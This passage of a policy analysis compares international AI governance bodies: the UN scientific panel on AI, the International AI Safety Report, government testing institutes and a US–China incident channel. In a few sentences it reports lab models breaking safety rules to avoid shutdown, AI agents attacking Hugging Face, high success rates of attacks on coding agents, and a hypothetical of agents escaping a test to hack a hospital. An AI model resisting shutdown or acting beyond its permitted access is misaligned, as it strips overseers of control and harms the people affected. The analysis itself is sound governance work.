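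A body that needs regular renewal can still last for years. The Security Council renewed the North Korea panel every year from 2010 to 2023, including twice after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia vetoed renewal only after the panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms supplies to Russia. But even a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of a veto is 5 per cent each time, a body has only about an even chance of surviving 14 renewals.

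The evidence that consensus leads to paralysis more often than to closure is weaker. The OSCE and the Wassenaar Arrangement both fit this pattern, but UNASUR also worked by consensus and fell apart within about two years after members first suspended participation. Paralysis seems to last as long as governments on both sides would rather stay in a blocked organization than leave it. Russia can speak to Western governments in the OSCE and influence the export lists in Wassenaar, so it would lose by leaving either. The six governments that suspended participation in UNASUR evidently thought they had less to lose.

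Most of the substitutes continued the work without its opponents. The MSMT reports on North Korea without Russia and China, and Western governments control chips without waiting for Wassenaar. In Georgia, likewise, an EU mission has monitored the ceasefire since October 2008, though it cannot enter the two breakaway regions that Russia supports. Ukraine is the exception, because donors and temporary expert missions only partly replaced the monitoring there. These cases are consistent with Debre and Dijkstra's finding that organizations with divided members are replaced more often but are not more likely to die. However, none of these substitutes is a formal successor of the kind they counted.

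All three disputes involve Russia and were shaped by the same war, so they are not independent tests and cannot show whether another powerful state would behave as Russia did. They can show how one refusal closes a body whose mandate has an expiry date. But they stand out because something went wrong, and a fair estimate of how often this happens would have to include the many renewals and consensus decisions that passed despite a quarrel.

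The founders might not have been able to avoid this problem by leaving out the expiry date. A government that is unsure about a new body may accept it for a year at a time but refuse to make it permanent. If Russia and China would have rejected a permanent panel in 2009, the annual renewal requirement made the panel's 15 years of work possible, although it also led to the panel's end in 2024.

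## How the existing AI bodies are built

The UN General Assembly set no expiry date for its scientific panel on AI. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments may review the panel and decide its future in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, but no clause closes it if they decide nothing. Its members' terms end in February 2029, and the Assembly would then have to appoint new ones. The Assembly can do so by vote, and no country has a veto there, so Russia could not close this panel as it closed the one on North Korea.

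Three other arrangements assess AI or pass information about it between governments: the International AI Safety Report, a network of government testing institutes, and a channel between the United States and China. None of the four gives international staff the right to enter a developer's premises.

### Forty experts without rules of procedure

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence must produce one report a year summarizing existing research, and it may add short briefs on particular subjects. It doesn't test models, and its reports should inform policy without prescribing it. According to Minkara, the idea came from an advisory body that had spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments lacked a shared factual basis.

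Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited applications and recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must declare their conflicts of interest. The panel includes two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

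Governments argued over how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators avoided the problem by adopting a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should make its rules. Member states wrote the equivalent rules for the IPCC, the climate panel, but the AI experts have to write their own.

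The panel is restricted to non-military work, a limit added late in the negotiations. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe the wider digital agreement that led to the panel. The United Nations draft of 17 July applied the word to the panel's own activities, as does the final text. The panel may therefore assess whether AI helps criminals break into a power station, but not how an army would use the same software.

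### Why the United States objected

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote, according to its own record. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was evidently willing to be the only country opposed to a text that day, but it did not ask for a vote on the panel.

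In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on appointing the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the result as 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

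The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the accompanying Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Supporters gave several replies. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, said they needed a fair part in shaping the future of AI. Spain's delegate argued that no state could build the necessary rules alone. The most direct reply came from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), whose *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the panel is not a regulator and will not set or enforce rules.

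That reply is correct about the panel's powers, but the American worry is also about what others might build on its findings. The panel's first report suggests a UN platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres went further and asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Times of Israel, 2026). A government that opposes UN regulation has some reason to see the panel as a first step towards it. The objection to the UN's competence is weaker, because a panel that summarizes published research takes no decision away from Washington.

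Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 experts as one list, so Ukraine could not vote against one without voting against the other 39. Britain voted in favour but asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

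### What the first report says about security

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, its experts held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel (2026) warns that AI can help attackers, become a target itself and make existing threats worse, and that methods for managing these risks are falling behind the technology.

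Its most detailed evidence concerns hacking, and much of it comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had already run five million times. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

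The panel cites Anthropic and Mozilla for this account. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, used the model to look for flaws in its own code. A company's praise for its own product is usually weak evidence, but the findings about individual flaws are more reliable because other programmers can read the public code and reproduce the flaws.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, although by its own figures the rise was between 1,300 and 2,000 per cent. The size of the rise depends on how hard Mozilla's engineers were looking as well as on how good the model was. The panel also reports that attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time. This is the highest documented rate, so a government cannot use it to judge how vulnerable a typical agent is.

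The panel writes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that some models in laboratories have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Later the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would have been a much stronger example than a laboratory test. The panel can respond to such events with a thematic brief. The subjects it has named include child safety, the environment, space and financial markets, but not security, though the list is open.

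The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but it cannot say how large the danger is. It also treats chemical and biological misuse in the military domain as outside its mandate, so it could study a terrorist group's attempt to grow anthrax but presumably not a state programme like Iraq's.

The panel acknowledges its lack of access. It writes that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", and that assurance therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill. It compares countries only by what outsiders can count. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China has 15 per cent. These figures do not cover unreleased models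 or unknown clusters.

The panel's experts read existing studies and agreed on a summary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official whose office supports the panel, claimed more than this in the press release from the United Nations (2026), where he described the report's findings as "independently verified".

They also worked fast, and the report contains some errors as a result. In the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In a later chapter, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, the comparison year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. Such errors do little harm by themselves, but the IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers also began as a small one. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely. It will write its next annual report for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's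 *Preliminary Report*.

No government had to approve the text. The experts state that they had full discretion over the content and that it represents a "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. The Assembly heard a briefing on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), but under the resolution governments can only express their views at such meetings. The weakness of this arrangement is that readers cannot tell which findings some members doubted. The International AI Safety Report handled this better by printing Ireland's dissent.

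### Four donors and 21 helpers

The Assembly gave the panel a yearly task but no new money, telling the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". It also invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, on condition that their contributions be made public. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the panel could not have done its work without them.

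Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* objects that the report names the donors but not the amounts. The amounts matter because a panel funded mostly by one donor is in a different position from one with four equal contributors. The critique also asks how the panel manages its members' interests. Candidates had to declare them, but a declaration protects readers only if they can see it or somebody acts on it.

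The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Ahmed alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026). Guterres had called the panel "fully independent" at the launch in July (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Publishing the sums and the members' declarations would let outsiders judge how serious the ties are.

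Some of the panel's links to the industry are already on record. Oweke counts four of the 40 experts whose main job is at a large American technology company. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of some of the few scientists who know how leading companies build their models. But an expert employed by one of those companies has an obvious conflict of interest when the panel discusses whether to trust that company's test results.

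The preliminary report lists 21 people in the panel's secretariat. Nine work for the UN's digital office, nine are rapporteurs from other UN bodies, and three from the UN's university help with editing and drafting. Those three answer to the panel on substance, which sensibly keeps UN officials away from the wording. Oweke recalls that governments did not want the digital office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and responsibility over AI. They asked for help from across the UN system instead, but the digital office coordinates the work and raises the funds.

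The panel's members are unpaid. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warns that scientists in poorer countries may struggle to take part if their institutions are short of resources. If those members had the least time for the panel, it would suffer more than most bodies, because it is supposed to correct a bias towards rich countries. Donations can pay for travel, but they can't easily free up a researcher's time.

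### Two days of talks a year

The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that travel costs and visas could keep some participants from poorer countries away from both cities.

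The Dialogue may last no more than two days and takes no binding decisions. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary in their own name, so no government can hold it up by refusing to sign. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting have a harder task, because the resolution asks them to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance. The review that may decide the panel's future will draw on these understandings.

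Governments will therefore judge the panel soon after its first full report. The experts know this and may be tempted to avoid findings that would annoy a large group of states in the Assembly.

### A report with a chair who holds the pen

The International AI Safety Report came out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and has no mandate from a treaty or UN resolution. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, again led the work.

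More than 30 governments, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominate people to an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. Bengio and the writers have the final word, so a government can argue against a passage through its adviser but cannot remove it.

The United States and China both had advisers for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. *Time* magazine reported that the United States then declined to back the 2026 edition, which was published anyway. An IPCC summary would have been harder to publish if such a large member had openly opposed it. But a government that has only nominated an adviser can freely disown the report's conclusions.

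The report depends more on Britain, because AISI, a British government institute, provides its secretariat. If the British government lost interest, Bengio would have to find another host. The arrangement has helped so far, because a small office with one sponsor can work quickly. In the autumn of 2025, the writers issued two shorter updates because they judged that the evidence had changed too much to wait for the next edition.

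The UN panel relies heavily on the 2026 edition, citing it for the claim that safety depends on developers' goodwill, for its account of alignment problems, and for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is complete or wait until it may be too late. The same conclusion in both reports therefore does not count as two independent findings.

### Institutes that can run their own tests

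AISI also belongs to a network of government institutes that test AI models. Its founding members, who first met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

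The network's members test models themselves, which the UN panel and the safety report do not. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, they tested Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, and compared results on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. A second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. In 2025 a third examined agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

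The institutes used these exercises mainly to compare methods. If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their instructions, translations or marking. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban did much the same during their long trials, and governments could later rely on the design. The institutes have so far rehearsed on models that anyone can download. They have not shown that ten governments could jointly test an unreleased model that its developer regards as a trade secret.

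Access to unreleased models depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. The network has no treaty and cannot order a member to share or publish anything. Each institute follows its own government's rules and the terms it has agreed with the developer.

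Published weights let an institute test a rival country's models without its permission. In September 2025 the American institute reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary promptly presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The tests may well have been sound, but Chinese readers had as little reason to trust them as Americans would have to trust a Chinese test of Claude. China was not a founding member of the network, so no Chinese institute had helped to design a test method that both countries could accept.

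A government can also cut off foreign testers altogether. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from some of its systems, after a report that users could get round the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic disputed the report but switched the systems off worldwide, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards. The order was aimed at hackers, but it would also have shut out foreign institutes and 38 of the UN panel's 40 members. The United States could therefore control part of the evidence with a single order, even though it had lost the vote on the panel by 115 votes.

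### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. They had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

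An incident channel has a narrower purpose than a scientific panel. Suppose AI agents from an American company escape a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials have to decide quickly whether the US government ordered it. Washington could use the channel to explain what happened and help them stop the agents. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the explanation alone proves little. Technical records would make the explanation more convincing, because Chinese engineers could compare them with what they had seen on the hospital's network.

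Either government can stop such a channel by not answering, so it may be unavailable during a dispute, when an accident would be most dangerous. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February, when American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023.

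Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the new channel works, because governments rarely publish the private warnings they give one another, and a month without messages would prove little. Scientists in other countries learn nothing from the channel unless the US or Chinese government tells them.

### One report, two reports or inspectors

Before the UN panel existed, researchers disagreed about whether one body could satisfy both scientists and governments. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, thought it could not. They wanted the UN to lead a broad assessment that every country could help shape, while a separate, more independent group examined the risks of the most advanced systems in depth. They thought a single UN report would also have to cover development, jobs and human rights, and would struggle to address any of its topics both quickly and thoroughly.

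The preliminary report partly supports them. Security, AI systems and the environment share one of its seven sets of findings. The safety report has more room to cover the same risks, so the world now has roughly the two assessments that the Carnegie paper recommended. But both depend on the same developers for evidence and on Bengio for leadership. If companies stopped publishing test results, both would be weaker.

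The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a single panel with an advisory council that would approve the final report. The council would seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority. The initiative argued that an AI panel would cover more subjects than any earlier scientific panel, and that the General Assembly already uses two-thirds votes for its most important questions.

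Governments gave nobody outside the panel a right to approve its report, so neither consensus nor the two-thirds rule applies. This protects findings better than Oxford's design would. A council could still have been useful, since governments would find it harder to ignore a report that two-thirds of its members had approved. But if the United States or China were outvoted, the majority would get its report and might lose the cooperation of the country that holds the evidence.

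Other proposals would give an international body its own access. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that projects above a certain capability or amount of computing would eventually need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems, limit their use and require audits. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposed an organization that would inspect governments to check whether they regulated their developers properly. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from countries that failed the check.

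Trager's plan would expose fewer company secrets, because national regulators would do most of the work inside the laboratories. But it requires governments to punish one another through trade, which they are reluctant to do to a large economy. OpenAI's version would produce better evidence, but with a more direct trade-off between transparency and security. According to the UN panel, the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If both refused to admit inspectors, there would be little to inspect, however many other countries joined.

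In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's advisory body recommended setting up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue immediately. It said governments might have to consider an agency with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. In Barbados, Guterres asked for "independent and credible oversight", which could include such an agency but doesn't require one. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists what he hoped the summit would encourage, including comparable assessments, common terms, lessons from serious incidents and local capacity to test AI. Existing bodies could do all of that without inspectors if developers and their governments supply the information.

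| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | Network of institutes | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | General Assembly resolution | A summit commitment, no treaty | Agreement among institutes, no treaty | Announcement by the two governments |
| **Who appoints** | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Each government runs its own institute | Each government sends its own officials |
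| **Access to developers** | None by right; published research and what companies share | None by right; published research and what companies share | Voluntary agreements, or weights that anyone can download | Only through each side's own authorities |
| **Approval of the text** | The experts, by broad consensus | The chair and writers, after advice | Participants for joint tests; each institute for its own | Each side decides what to tell the other |
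| **Staff and money** | 21 named staff, most from the UN's digital office and other UN bodies; three governments and a foundation as donors | A secretariat inside AISI | National budgets, with Britain as coordinator | The two governments' own officials |
| **Term** | Members serve until February 2029; possible decision in the 2027–28 session | No fixed end | No fixed end | Lasts while both sides want it |
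| **Which state could stop it** | None alone; the Assembly could by vote | Britain, unless another host stepped in | None alone, but each can withdraw its institute | Either |
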